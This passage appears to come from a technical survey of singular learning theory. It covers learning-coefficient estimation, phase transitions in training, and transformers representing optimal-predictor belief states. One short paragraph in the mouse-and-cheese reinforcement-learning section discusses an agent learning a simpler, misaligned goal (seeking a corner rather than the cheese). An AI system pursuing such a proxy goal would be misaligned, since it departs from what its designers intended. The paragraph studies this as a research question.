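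The researchers also multiplied one layer's weights by a constant and divided the next layer's by the same constant, which leaves the function unchanged. The estimate did not change when the constant varied over eight orders of magnitude. However, they had adjusted each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling, which requires knowing the symmetry in advance.

Furman and Lau say that the accuracy of learning coefficient estimates for nonlinear networks will remain unverified until mathematicians can calculate more true values. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact local coefficient for any polynomial in two variables, but these polynomials are much simpler than a transformer.

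### How the choice of sampler matters

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) built a stricter test with deep linear networks by calculating the true coefficient at the exact point where each chain starts. Some chains started at "special" points, where each layer has only the rank that the target matrix needs, which makes the loss as degenerate as possible. Others started at "generic" points, where the layers have random ranks and the loss is usually less degenerate. They tested special points in networks of up to 100 million parameters, but generic points only in networks of up to about 10,000, because the exact calculation takes too much computation in larger ones.

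One study compared plain SGLD with four related samplers. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD adapt each parameter's step size to its recent gradients. SGHMC adds momentum, and SGNHT also adjusts its friction to control the temperature. At special parameters in large networks, the two adaptive samplers gave accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less between runs. They were also better at ranking networks by their true coefficients. Plain SGLD could reach the right average, but many of its chains diverged at the step sizes where it did.

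All five samplers gave more variable estimates at special parameters than at generic ones. SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic parameters but too low at special ones. Those from RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were consistently too high at generic parameters, and Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain why. In these small networks, SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall.

These biases could distort comparisons between networks. If training moved a network from a generic point to a special one, SGLD would exaggerate the fall in its coefficient. Researchers do not know which kind of point a trained transformer resembles, so they cannot simply correct for the bias.

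Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried the samplers on single attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, in a four-layer language model. RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent estimates than SGLD. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed obviously, while SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number. They still prefer RMSPropSGLD partly for this reason, since a plausible but wrong estimate is hard to detect when the true value is unknown.

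Existing theorems do not explain why any of these samplers work here. The usual proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with the distance from some point. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so this assumption holds only for a single layer. For the loss w⁴, an SGLD step multiplies w by 1 − 2snβw², apart from the noise and the pull. Once w² exceeds 1/(snβ), each step overshoots by more than the last, and the chain diverges. Noise will eventually push w that far, although it may take much longer than any real run.

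Watanabe's theorem does not apply exactly either, because it requires a bounded neighbourhood, and the quadratic pull gives distant points less weight without excluding them. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the pull leaves the coefficient unchanged for suitable γ. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe the samplers' ability to extract local information as "a phenomenon which currently lacks theoretical explanation".

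Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of singularity. Their learning coefficient always equals half the local codimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of best settings. In general, half the codimension is only an upper limit. For example, the loss w⁴ has one such direction, so the limit is 1/2, but its coefficient is 1/4. Accuracy on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the samplers would be on losses this flat.

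### When the trained point is not a minimum

The LLC is defined at a local minimum of the population loss, but real training rarely stops at one. Weight decay alone can keep training from reaching one, because it adds a penalty on large weights, so training ends where slightly larger weights would still lower the loss.

Suppose the trained point lies partway up the side of a bowl, and further descent could lower the loss by Δ. If the chain explores the whole bowl, the estimate is about λ − nβΔ. A Δ of 0.01 lowers the estimate by 720 when nβ = 72,000, but by only 0.5 when nβ = 50. A researcher can tell that something is wrong if the estimate is negative, but a positive estimate may also be far too low.

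If the loss has a constant gradient g and no minimum nearby, the pull toward the trained weights, with strength γ, determines how far the sampling chain moves, and the estimate is −(nβg)²/γ. For nβ = 1,000, g = 0.01 and γ = 1, this is −100. Doubling γ changes it to −50, so the estimate depends on the choice of γ as well as on the network.

Chen and Murfet partly defend estimates made at points that are not exact minima of the loss on real text. The estimates are insensitive to weak patterns in the data, so it may be enough for a point to be close to a minimum once those patterns are removed. This helps if the remaining slope comes from the weak patterns, but not if the network is still learning strong ones.

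Researchers can also estimate the coefficient with a different loss from the one used in training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses one fixed loss to compare agents trained with different settings. This is valid in this case because the relevant sets of minima are the same for all settings.

### The local Bayesian model

Another reply is to drop the requirement that the weights be at a minimum of the loss. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* treats the neighbourhood of any checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from during training, as a "local Bayesian model". Its prior is a Gaussian centred on the checkpoint, and its posterior is the distribution that SGLD is meant to sample. This posterior exists whether or not the checkpoint is at a minimum, and its averages describe a Bayesian learner that starts near the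 checkpoint. Experiments are needed to determine whether they also describe what SGD does.

The paper uses this model to measure susceptibilities, which are responses to small changes in the data. Let h be a parameter of the data distribution, L the average loss on those data, and φ some function of the weights, such as the loss on a fixed data set. A small change δh multiplies the posterior weight of each setting by about exp(−nβ δh ∂L/∂h). Settings whose loss falls gain weight, and the average of φ shifts accordingly. Dividing this shift by nβ δh gives the susceptibility:

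χ = −Cov(φ, ∂L/∂h)

The covariance is over the local posterior, so researchers can estimate the response without changing the data or retraining the network.

In one experiment, a transformer with 15 million parameters learned to predict 16 × 16 grids one square at a time. The researchers made the training grids by filling each square with probability h and discarding grids without a connected path of filled squares from bottom to top. They then measured the part of the susceptibility that came from squares that had to be filled for a path to exist, given the squares the network had already seen. This part was larger when h was small, which they took to mean that sparser grids would teach the network more about paths.

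They tested this by retraining. Networks trained mostly on sparser grids learned to produce tall connected clusters faster, and those trained mostly on denser grids learned more slowly. The loss and the size of its gradient did not predict this. A simpler measure, which compares the gradient's direction for each h with its direction on the critical squares, ranked the values of h consistently but less clearly, so part of the prediction may not require posterior sampling.

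In a second experiment, a transformer predicted the motion of 64 colliding particles. The susceptibility of its attention heads to the total collision force changed from positive to negative just as the transformer's errors on colliding particles fell rapidly. The susceptibility of the whole network showed no such change, so detecting it depended on choosing the right part of the network to measure.

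The settings in these experiments were far from those in Watanabe's theorem. The first transformer saw about 16.8 million grids, so the theorem's β = 1/log n would make nβ about a million. The researchers used 50, a temperature some 20,000 times higher. They chose the settings by checking that the loss levelled off and that independent chains agreed, and acknowledge that they did not systematically test other settings. The successful prediction is good evidence that the neighbourhood of a checkpoint contains useful information about further training, but it does not show that an LLC estimated there would be numerically correct.

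### Invariant, response or statistic

We can interpret an LLC estimate as the exponent in Watanabe's theorem, as the response of the loss to noise at a particular temperature, or as a statistic that is useful because it correlates with something else.

Lau and colleagues prove that the exponent stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of the parameters' coordinates, but they point out that the volume at a fixed excess loss does not. An estimate at a fixed temperature can also change. For example, measuring a weight in units ten times larger multiplies the curvature in that direction by 100, which can push it above the cutoff set by γ or the chain length.

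Lau and colleagues note that physicists would call the learning coefficient a heat capacity, the rate at which average energy rises with temperature. As a measure of that response, the estimate is meaningful even when it differs from the exponent. The table shows the estimates a perfect sampler would give with no pull toward the trained weights. In the last row, a and b lie between −1 and 1.

| Loss | True coefficient | Estimate at nβ = 50 | Estimate at nβ = 72,000 |
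|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| w⁴ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| w⁴ + 0.0001w² | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a²b² | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The third loss behaves like w⁴ at both temperatures, so even an estimate that barely changes between them can be half the true coefficient. The extra logarithm makes the last loss's estimate approach 1/2 more slowly, and that estimate also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. At nβ = 72,000, it is 0.25 when a and b are limited to between −0.1 and 0.1, and 0.46 when they can range from −10 to 10. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) therefore treats the localization radius as part of what is measured, and reports results for several radii instead of choosing one after seeing the results.

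When the estimate is used as a statistic, it only has to rank networks usefully. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on small colour photographs and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum went with lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even among networks whose training loss had fallen to zero. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) similarly relates the estimate for transformers to how far one can compress them.

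The ResNet18 result does not show that the better networks were more singular, because with a curvature cutoff near 0.25, flatter but equally singular minima would also give lower estimates. Lau and colleagues note that the estimator resembles older measures of flatness, which average the rise in loss under random changes to the weights. They also say that they cannot calibrate these estimates and that only comparisons under the same conditions are informative. Much longer chains could help to distinguish greater singularity from greater flatness, because their estimates would include more of the weakly curved directions that the short runs missed.

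## Do the transitions predicted for the posterior occur during training?

In the earlier example of regions A and B, the posterior switched from a simple solution to a more accurate one near 48,600 examples. Training runs also change abruptly, with the loss staying level for a long time and then dropping. Singular learning theorists suspect the two kinds of change are related and look for a connection by estimating the LLC at successive checkpoints.

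### Two kinds of transition

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) defines Bayesian and dynamical transitions separately. In a Bayesian transition, two regions of parameter space swap places in the posterior's ranking as the number of examples grows. In a dynamical transition, a single training run stays near one critical point (a point where the gradient is zero) and later moves to another, often while the data set stays the same.

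A transition can occur in the posterior without occurring in training, and vice versa. A ridge between regions A and B doesn't affect the posterior, but it can keep a training run in A long after the posterior has moved to B. Conversely, with 10,000 examples the posterior overwhelmingly favours A, but B has the lower loss, so a run that reached a downhill path from A to B would follow it.

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis that whenever training moves from one region to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some sample size. Training usually lowers the loss, so the hypothesis mainly requires the learning coefficient to rise. If the new region had both a lower loss and a lower coefficient, then, ignoring constant terms, the posterior would put more mass on it than on the old one at every sample size, and there would be no switch.

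### Polygons in a toy model

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on a toy model of superposition, a small network that stores more features than it has dimensions. It compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has six columns of two numbers each, so each input has its own arrow in the plane. The vector b holds six biases. Only one input at a time is nonzero, and its value is random between 0 and 1.

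At many critical points of the loss, the arrows form a regular polygon. In the 6-gon, every input has an arrow. In the 5-gon, the network ignores one input and outputs zero for it. In the 5⁺-gon, the network also ignores one input but outputs that input's average value, 1/12. The losses are 0.0687 for the 5-gon, 0.0618 for the 5⁺-gon and 0.0482 for the 6-gon.

Each coefficient here is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. The network has 18 parameters, and rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so the 6-gon has 17 such directions and a coefficient of 8.5. In the 5-gon, the unused arrow and its bias can also change without affecting the loss, which removes three more directions and gives a coefficient of 7. The 5⁺-gon has a coefficient of 8.5 because its extra bias must take an exact value.

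From these numbers, the free energy formula predicts that the posterior switches from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at 601 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten data sets of each size and saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is a success for a large-sample formula, but the prediction relies on a constant term that they estimated from the prior. Without that term, the formula puts the switch at about 445 examples.

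They then ran SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a 4-gon so that runs would pass through critical points with high loss. Fewer than 10 of the 30 runs made a transition. In those that did, the loss plateaued at values matching known critical points, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC, a pattern they call opposing staircases. Another 400 runs, started from samples of the posterior given 100 examples, plateaued at the same kinds of points.

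Chen and colleagues list eight different transitions in their SGD runs. Their free energy curves suggest a Bayesian counterpart for six. The other two are inconclusive because the predicted switch occurs at such a small sample size that slightly different constants could remove it. Most of the eight involve variants of the 4-gon, whose coefficients they had to estimate. The table shows three transitions between better-understood points. The 4⁺-gon ignores two inputs and outputs the average value for one of them. The last sample size in the table follows from the losses and coefficients above.

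| Transition | Predicted sample size | Seen in posterior samples | Seen in SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺-gon to 5-gon | 380 | Unclear below 400 examples | Yes |
| 5-gon to 6-gon | 601 | Yes, at 600–700 | No |
| 5-gon to 5⁺-gon | About 1,600 | Too rare to observe | Yes |

SGD never made the clearest Bayesian transition. Chen and colleagues suggest that a high barrier may separate the two polygons, or that the transition is very unlikely at any given step.

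The mismatch is sharper for the posterior given the 1,000 examples that SGD used. According to the formula, this posterior favours the 6-gon over the 5-gon by about 1,700 to 1, and the 5-gon over the 5⁺-gon by about 30 to 1, though the second ratio is rough because the constants are approximate. Yet SGD moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, not to the 6-gon.

The Bayesian counterpart of that second move is also fairly weak. By 1,600 examples, the 6-gon dominates the posterior, and the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon each hold only about one part in 200 million of it. Because these two regions swap order, the change still counts as an antecedent under the hypothesis, even though a learner that sampled from the posterior would almost never be in either.

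### Stages in a small language model

Nobody can list the critical points of a transformer, so Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, started from LLC estimates instead. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, estimated its LLC throughout training, and treated each plateau in the smoothed curve as a boundary between stages. Then they looked for changes in what the model could do and how it worked.

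| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it |
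| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The stage boundaries came from the LLC alone, so their match with recognizable changes is evidence that the LLC estimate responds to something real. Training runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages. But the theory did not predict when the stages would occur or what the model would learn in them. Hoogland and colleagues describe the link with Bayesian transitions as an analogy that guided their method, and they leave to future work whether changes in the LLC cause changes in the model.

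The estimated LLC also fell during the third stage. In a second transformer, which learned to do regression from examples in its input, the estimate fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000 while performance on typical inputs kept improving. If the estimates are accurate, these decreases contradict the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which requires the LLC to rise when the loss falls. But the estimator is unreliable away from a minimum, so the decreases could be an artefact. Hoogland and colleagues note that a lower LLC at constant loss would reduce the free energy, but they consider a full explanation of these stages an open problem.

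In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC of individual attention heads in the same language model over training. To estimate it for one head, they let the sampler move only that head's weights and kept all others fixed. Heads that ended up with the same function had LLC curves of similar shape, and a clustering algorithm given only the curves recovered the groups. In the second layer, heads with higher estimates tended to have memorized a larger number of common token sequences, while induction heads had lower estimates.

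Wang and colleagues also predicted how the estimates would change when the loss uses only code. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so the estimate for induction heads should rise, and the estimate for heads that memorize sequences uncommon in code should fall. Both predictions were correct. Two induction heads had almost the same estimate on general text, but one had a much higher estimate on code. They inferred that this head specialized in patterns common in code, and switching it off did hurt the network's predictions most around punctuation and special characters. These results support predictions about what parts of a network do, but they do not test whether the posterior determines when those parts form.

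### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* comes closer to predicting transitions in advance. It extends Watanabe's formula to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible, replaces the loss. The proof covers environments, including deterministic ones, in which no episode can earn more than the optimal return from its starting point. The paper then predicts that under SGD, regret will fall in sudden steps between plateaus and the LLC will rise at each step. Other researchers had already seen plateaus in reinforcement learning, so the prediction about the LLC is more informative.

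The agent was a mouse that looked for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest. Training usually passed through three stages. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 models, the average estimated LLC was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

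The second prediction was therefore correct, although the researchers chose the settings that most often produced two transitions. The theory did not predict how many steps would come before each transition. In the last stage, the estimate drifted down in every run while the mouse's behaviour barely changed.

Some runs skipped the middle stage when rewards lost little value with delay and the cheese was often away from the corner. The free energy formula can explain this. With the average estimates above, the coefficient rises by 98 at the first transition and by 203 at the second. Ignoring constant terms, the middle stage has the lowest free energy at some sample size only if the first transition lowers regret by at least 0.48 times as much as the second. When rewards lose little value with delay, the mouse gains little by heading directly for the corner, so the formula predicts the direction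 of the effect correctly. But a smaller gain usually means a weaker gradient too, so this observation is not specific evidence for the posterior explanation. Researchers could test the threshold itself, because regret can be calculated exactly in this environment.

The explanation matters for the earlier worry about simple, misaligned solutions. If training had stopped in the middle stage, the mouse would have sought the corner when the designer wanted it to seek the cheese. More data would solve this problem if the posterior governs training, but more steps might be enough if the transition is delayed only because the gradient is still small.

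### Grokking on a fixed data set

Grokking is generalization that occurs long after a network has fitted its training data. The data set usually stays the same throughout, so grokking cannot be a Bayesian transition as Chen and colleagues define it. At most, it is a delayed move to a region that had higher posterior probability all along.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* uses the LLC to identify which solution the posterior favors, and treats the timing of the move to that solution as dependent on the optimizer. Its main experiment trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to add numbers modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. Training accuracy rose almost immediately. The estimated LLC, calculated from training data alone, climbed to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new pairs rose.

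One would expect this fall if SGD moved from a complex solution that memorizes to a simpler one that generalizes. But the total curvature of the loss peaked and fell at about the same time as the LLC, so the LLC added little information during the transition. The two measures differed only afterwards, when the LLC kept falling and the curvature rose.

The paper's formulas do not clearly predict the fall. For addition modulo p with K hidden units, they give a coefficient of at most pK/2 for memorization and K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical generalizing solution. In this experiment, those values are 27,136 and 80,896, so the generalizing solution has the higher value. The comparison is not quite fair because the first formula treats the hidden layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. According to the paper, the second value is also lower if the trained network uses fewer distinct hidden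 units, but the network would have to use at most 343 of its 1,024 units to bring it below 27,136. The experiments did confirm that the final estimate grows in proportion to both p and K.

Lakkapragada tested a hypothesis borrowed from chemistry, that the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the memorizing and generalizing solutions. Of 500 networks trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 53, 168 grokked. A plot of the logarithm of the waiting time against the change in free energy had a consistent downward slope, but the points were widely scattered. Lakkapragada counts this as support, although the formula as written implies an upward slope if the effective temperature is positive. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, even the direction of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada detected transitions.

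The hypothesis itself also has a problem. In Wang and Zhu's formula for Langevin dynamics, the waiting time depends mainly on the height of the barrier between two regions, and the free energies of the regions do not determine that height. Lakkapragada lists measuring the barrier as future work.

Researchers disagree about whether grokking is a phase transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) surveys accounts that treat it as an abrupt transition in a large network and one that compares it to the slow relaxation of glass. According to the paper, a long delay and a sharp change are not enough by themselves to identify the type of transition.

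### Plateaus without a posterior

Gradient descent can produce plateaus and sudden drops with no noise and no posterior. Suppose a linear network must learn two components with strengths 3 and 1, and represents each as a product of two weights:

L = ½(3 − a₁b₁)² + ½(1 − a₂b₂)²

When all four weights are zero, the gradient is zero, but the loss falls if a₁ and b₁ grow together. Such a point is called a saddle. If the weights start at 0.001, each pair grows exponentially at a rate set by the strength of its component. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the first product is halfway to its target at time 2.5 and the second at time 6.9. The loss therefore drops from 5 to about 0.5, stays there while the weights are near a second saddle, and then drops to zero.

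Theorists call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, use it to explain why fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks learn solutions of increasing complexity. They count a solution as simple if a few hidden units can express it. In linear networks, the rank of the solution rises during training.

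Other papers describe the transitions in particular networks in more detail. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in loss for two-layer networks that start with small weights. It approximates training by alternating between two steps. Inactive neurons first compete to become useful, and active neurons then reduce the loss. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) restates an earlier result for a simplified attention layer with d input directions. The layer has 2^d families of fixed points, one for each subset of directions it may have learned, and training adds the directions one at a time, strongest first. The evidence for deep ReLU networks is less complete. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves results about how gradient descent leaves the first saddle but only suggests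 that it then visits others.

This account also predicts opposing staircases, in which the loss falls in steps while the learning coefficient rises. In the matrix example discussed earlier, targets of higher rank had higher learning coefficients, so a run that adds components one by one passes through solutions with successively lower loss and higher coefficients. Chen and colleagues point out that their toy model is closely related, since without the ReLU it becomes principal component analysis, which gradient descent is known to learn by passing a series of saddles. A rise in the LLC at each drop in loss is therefore weak evidence that training follows the transitions predicted for the posterior.

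### How to tell the two explanations apart

The two explanations make different predictions when training conditions change. In the Bayesian explanation, transitions depend on the number of examples, while under gradient flow they depend on the starting point and on the number of steps times the learning rate.

| Change | If the posterior sets the timing | If saddles set the timing |
|---|---|---|
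| Start with much smaller weights | Transition after the same number of examples | Longer plateaus |
| Use ten times as many fresh examples per step | A tenth as many steps | About the same number of steps |
| Keep training on a small, fixed data set | The run stays with the simple solution | The run moves on if it can lower the training loss |
| Remove most of the data after a transition | The run can return to the simple solution, even if its loss is higher | The run does not climb back |

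The first test is the easiest to quantify. In the two-component example, starting the weights at a millionth instead of a thousandth delays the two drops from times 2.5 and 6.9 to 4.8 and 13.8. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) proves similar scaling in an attention model, where the first stage of training lasts for a time proportional to log(1/ε) if the starting weights have size ε. The attention weights remain tiny throughout that stage. The second test needs batches large enough that noise hardly matters, because otherwise changing the batch size also changes the noise.

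The toy model of superposition provides some evidence on the third test. SGD moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, although according to the formula the posterior for that set gives more probability to the 5-gon. The move lowered the loss but raised the free energy.

Experiments that compare finished networks trained on data sets of different sizes support the Bayesian picture more strongly. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, including the description of the model itself. Like the free energy formula, this predicts that a learner uses simple shortcuts on small data sets and switches to complex features once their better predictions outweigh the extra complexity. As the data set grew, their trained networks switched features in the same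 order as the best compressors.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* predicts both the location and the type of a transition. Its network has one attention layer and must output the previous token at every position in a random sequence. The theory gives a posterior over attention patterns, in which the two competing patterns are attending equally to all tokens and copying the previous one. With softmax attention, the standard kind, the most probable pattern jumps from equal attention to copying at about 300 training sequences. With linear attention, a simpler variant, the network first begins to attend equally to all tokens and then shifts gradually toward copying. Both Bayesian sampling and ordinary training with Adam confirmed the transition.

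This is the strongest evidence here that a transition in the posterior can appear in trained networks, but it concerns where training ends for a given amount of data. A small data set also changes the training loss, so part of the effect could occur in any learner that minimizes that loss. For linear attention, the paper also plots the paths that training took. They do not follow the slope of the posterior's effective landscape, because the optimizer changes the weights and does not change the attention patterns directly.

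## Do trained networks represent the states of an optimal predictor?

The theorems of computational mechanics describe what information an optimal predictor has to store. They don't cover how a network learns, so only experiments can show whether gradient descent produces networks that store the same information. Researchers train transformers on data from artificial sources whose optimal predictor they can calculate, then compare that predictor's states with the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output.

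### Causal states and belief states

Causal states, which group pasts with the same implications for the future, are the most compact memory an optimal predictor can have. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that any other grouping that is as accurate and as small is essentially the same one. They also proved that the current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state, so a predictor never has to reread the past. These results are about the source, whether or not anything learns to predict it. If a learner compresses the past into a single state and predicts as well as possible, that state must be enough to work out the causal state.

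The experiments use hidden Markov models, sources that move at random among hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. An observer who knows the model but sees only the symbols can keep a belief state, a probability for each hidden state. When symbol s arrives, the belief η (a row of probabilities) becomes

η′ = ηT^(s) / (ηT^(s)**1**)

The entry in row i and column j of T^(s) is the probability that a source in state i emits s and moves to state j. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator rescales the new belief to sum to one. If the model has no redundant states, different beliefs give different probabilities for some future sequence, so different beliefs correspond to different causal states.

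Two beliefs can agree about the next symbol but differ about later ones. Shai and colleagues give the example of a source that repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts with no idea of the position in the cycle and sees 01 can be sure that the random bit comes next. One who sees 10 knows that the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. Both observers should give a 50% chance that the next symbol is 0. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 for the first observer, and has a 25% chance of being 0 for the second.

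Most of the experiments use Mess3, a source with three hidden states, A, B and C, and three symbols, a, b and c. With a transition parameter of 0.15 and an emission parameter of 0.6, the source moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.15 and stays in its current state with probability 0.7. It then emits the symbol that matches the resulting state with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2.

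Suppose an observer starts with equal belief in all three states and sees an a. Allowing for a possible move leaves the belief uniform, and the observer then uses the symbol to update it to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Allowing for the next possible move makes the belief less certain, at (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). If the next symbol is also an a, the observer multiplies these numbers by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and rescales them, which gives about (0.735, 0.133, 0.133).

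A belief about which of the three states the machine is in consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Observing the symbol a moves any belief into a smaller, distorted copy of the triangle near corner A. That copy contains three smaller copies, one for each possible previous symbol, and so on. The reachable beliefs form a fractal. Although a three-state machine can generate Mess3, an optimal predictor has to distinguish infinitely many beliefs.

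### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict Mess3 and recorded its residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers at each position to which every layer adds its output. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these numbers that best matched the three belief probabilities. The result looked like the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

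The fractal appeared gradually over training, and the regression's error fell as the network's predictions improved. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made the regression map everything to the middle of the triangle, so it cannot produce a fractal from arbitrary activations.

Mess3 is a weak test of whether a network represents more than the next-symbol probabilities. In the worked example, the probability that the next symbol is "a" equals 0.26 plus 0.22 times the belief in state A, so the belief is a rescaled version of the probabilities the network is already trained to output.

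A second source, called RRXOR, tests this better. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The optimal predictor has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next bit. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between these states in the network's representation matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-bit probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. The network therefore kept distinctions that mattered only for later predictions. However, the regression recovered the whole geometry only when it combined all the layers.

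The theorems do not guarantee either result. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it does not have to compress the past into one state. It also does not have to store beliefs in a form that can be recovered by linear regression. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly but does not represent the beliefs linearly. The linear representation in trained networks is therefore a finding about gradient descent and this architecture.

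### How attention changes the calculation

The belief formula updates the belief one symbol at a time, and the effect of each symbol depends on the belief so far. Attention instead processes all the earlier tokens in parallel. An attention head computes a vector for each token and adds these vectors using nonnegative weights that sum to one. In the first layer, the vector for a token cannot depend on the tokens around it.

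Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a layer could do at best. It can start from the uniform belief and add a separate correction for each symbol, as if that symbol were the only one seen. In the worked example, an a that has just arrived adds (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). The correction shrinks with each step because the source may have moved since. The factor is one minus three times the transition parameter, or 0.55. Two a's in a row therefore give

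(0.333, 0.333, 0.333) + 1.55 × (0.267, −0.133, −0.133) ≈ (0.747, 0.127, 0.127)

This is close to the optimal belief, but the difference grows with longer runs of the same symbol:

| Symbols seen | Optimal belief in A, B, C | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| a, a | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 |
| a, a, a | 0.789, 0.106, 0.106 | 0.827, 0.086, 0.086 |
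| A long run of a's | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.926, 0.037, 0.037 |
| a, b | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 |

An optimal observer who already favours A learns less from another a, but the sum gives it the same weight every time.

Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 with various parameters. At the settings of the worked example, the attention weights fell by a factor of about 0.55 per step and hardly depended on which symbols appeared. The vectors that attention added pointed toward the corners of a triangle, one for each symbol. The activations after attention formed a fractal that matched the sum of corrections and differed visibly from the optimal beliefs. The layer's small feedforward network, applied to each position separately, then warped this fractal into one close to that of the optimal beliefs.

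So optimal prediction theory describes the intermediate stage only when combined with the limits of attention. Together they also predict that a single attention head will fail when the transition parameter is above 1/3. The source then usually leaves its current state, so a recent token a can be evidence against state A. The correction has to change sign at every step, which a single head cannot do because its attention weights are never negative. One-head transformers did predict worse in these cases and had incomplete belief geometries. A second head fixed this by adding vectors in the opposite direction.

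The account's predicted geometry after attention matched closely for emission parameters between 0.2 and 0.6 and less well outside that range. The weaker match at the upper end is understandable, because with an emission parameter of 0.85 and the same transition parameter, a long run of a's would take the first number to about 1.48, which is too large to be a probability. Piotrowski and colleagues also leave open why gradient descent finds this solution.

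### Sources with several parts

A belief over every state of a complicated source would need far too many numbers. Two independent Mess3 processes that emit one combined symbol have nine joint states, so a joint belief takes eight free numbers. An observer can instead keep a separate two-number belief about each process and multiply them to get the joint belief when needed. As processes are added, the count of free numbers grows exponentially for a joint belief but only linearly for separate beliefs.

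In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two forms transformers learn. They combined three Mess3 processes with two of another kind and gave each of the 432 possible combinations of symbols its own token, so the tokens did not reveal their five parts. The joint belief varies in 242 dimensions, while the five separate beliefs vary in 10 altogether. The network was wide enough to hold about half of the joint dimensions, and a larger network that could hold all of them gave similar results.

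Before training, about 100 dimensions were needed to capture 95% of the variance in the activations. This number fell below 10 early in training and then settled at 11. The joint belief would have needed 135 dimensions. The directions that represented different parts overlapped at first but became nearly perpendicular. Even the network's vectors for single tokens, before any layer processed them, reflected the hidden five-part structure.

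The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell whether a given token is informative about all five parts or about none, so the beliefs about the parts become linked, and keeping a separate belief about each part is no longer accurate. At every noise level, the networks' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps. With heavier noise, they later expanded into more dimensions as training continued to lower the loss. A network whose training stopped early would therefore hold a simplified version of the optimal belief. This resembles the saddle-to-saddle dynamics described earlier, in which gradient descent learns simple solutions first, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

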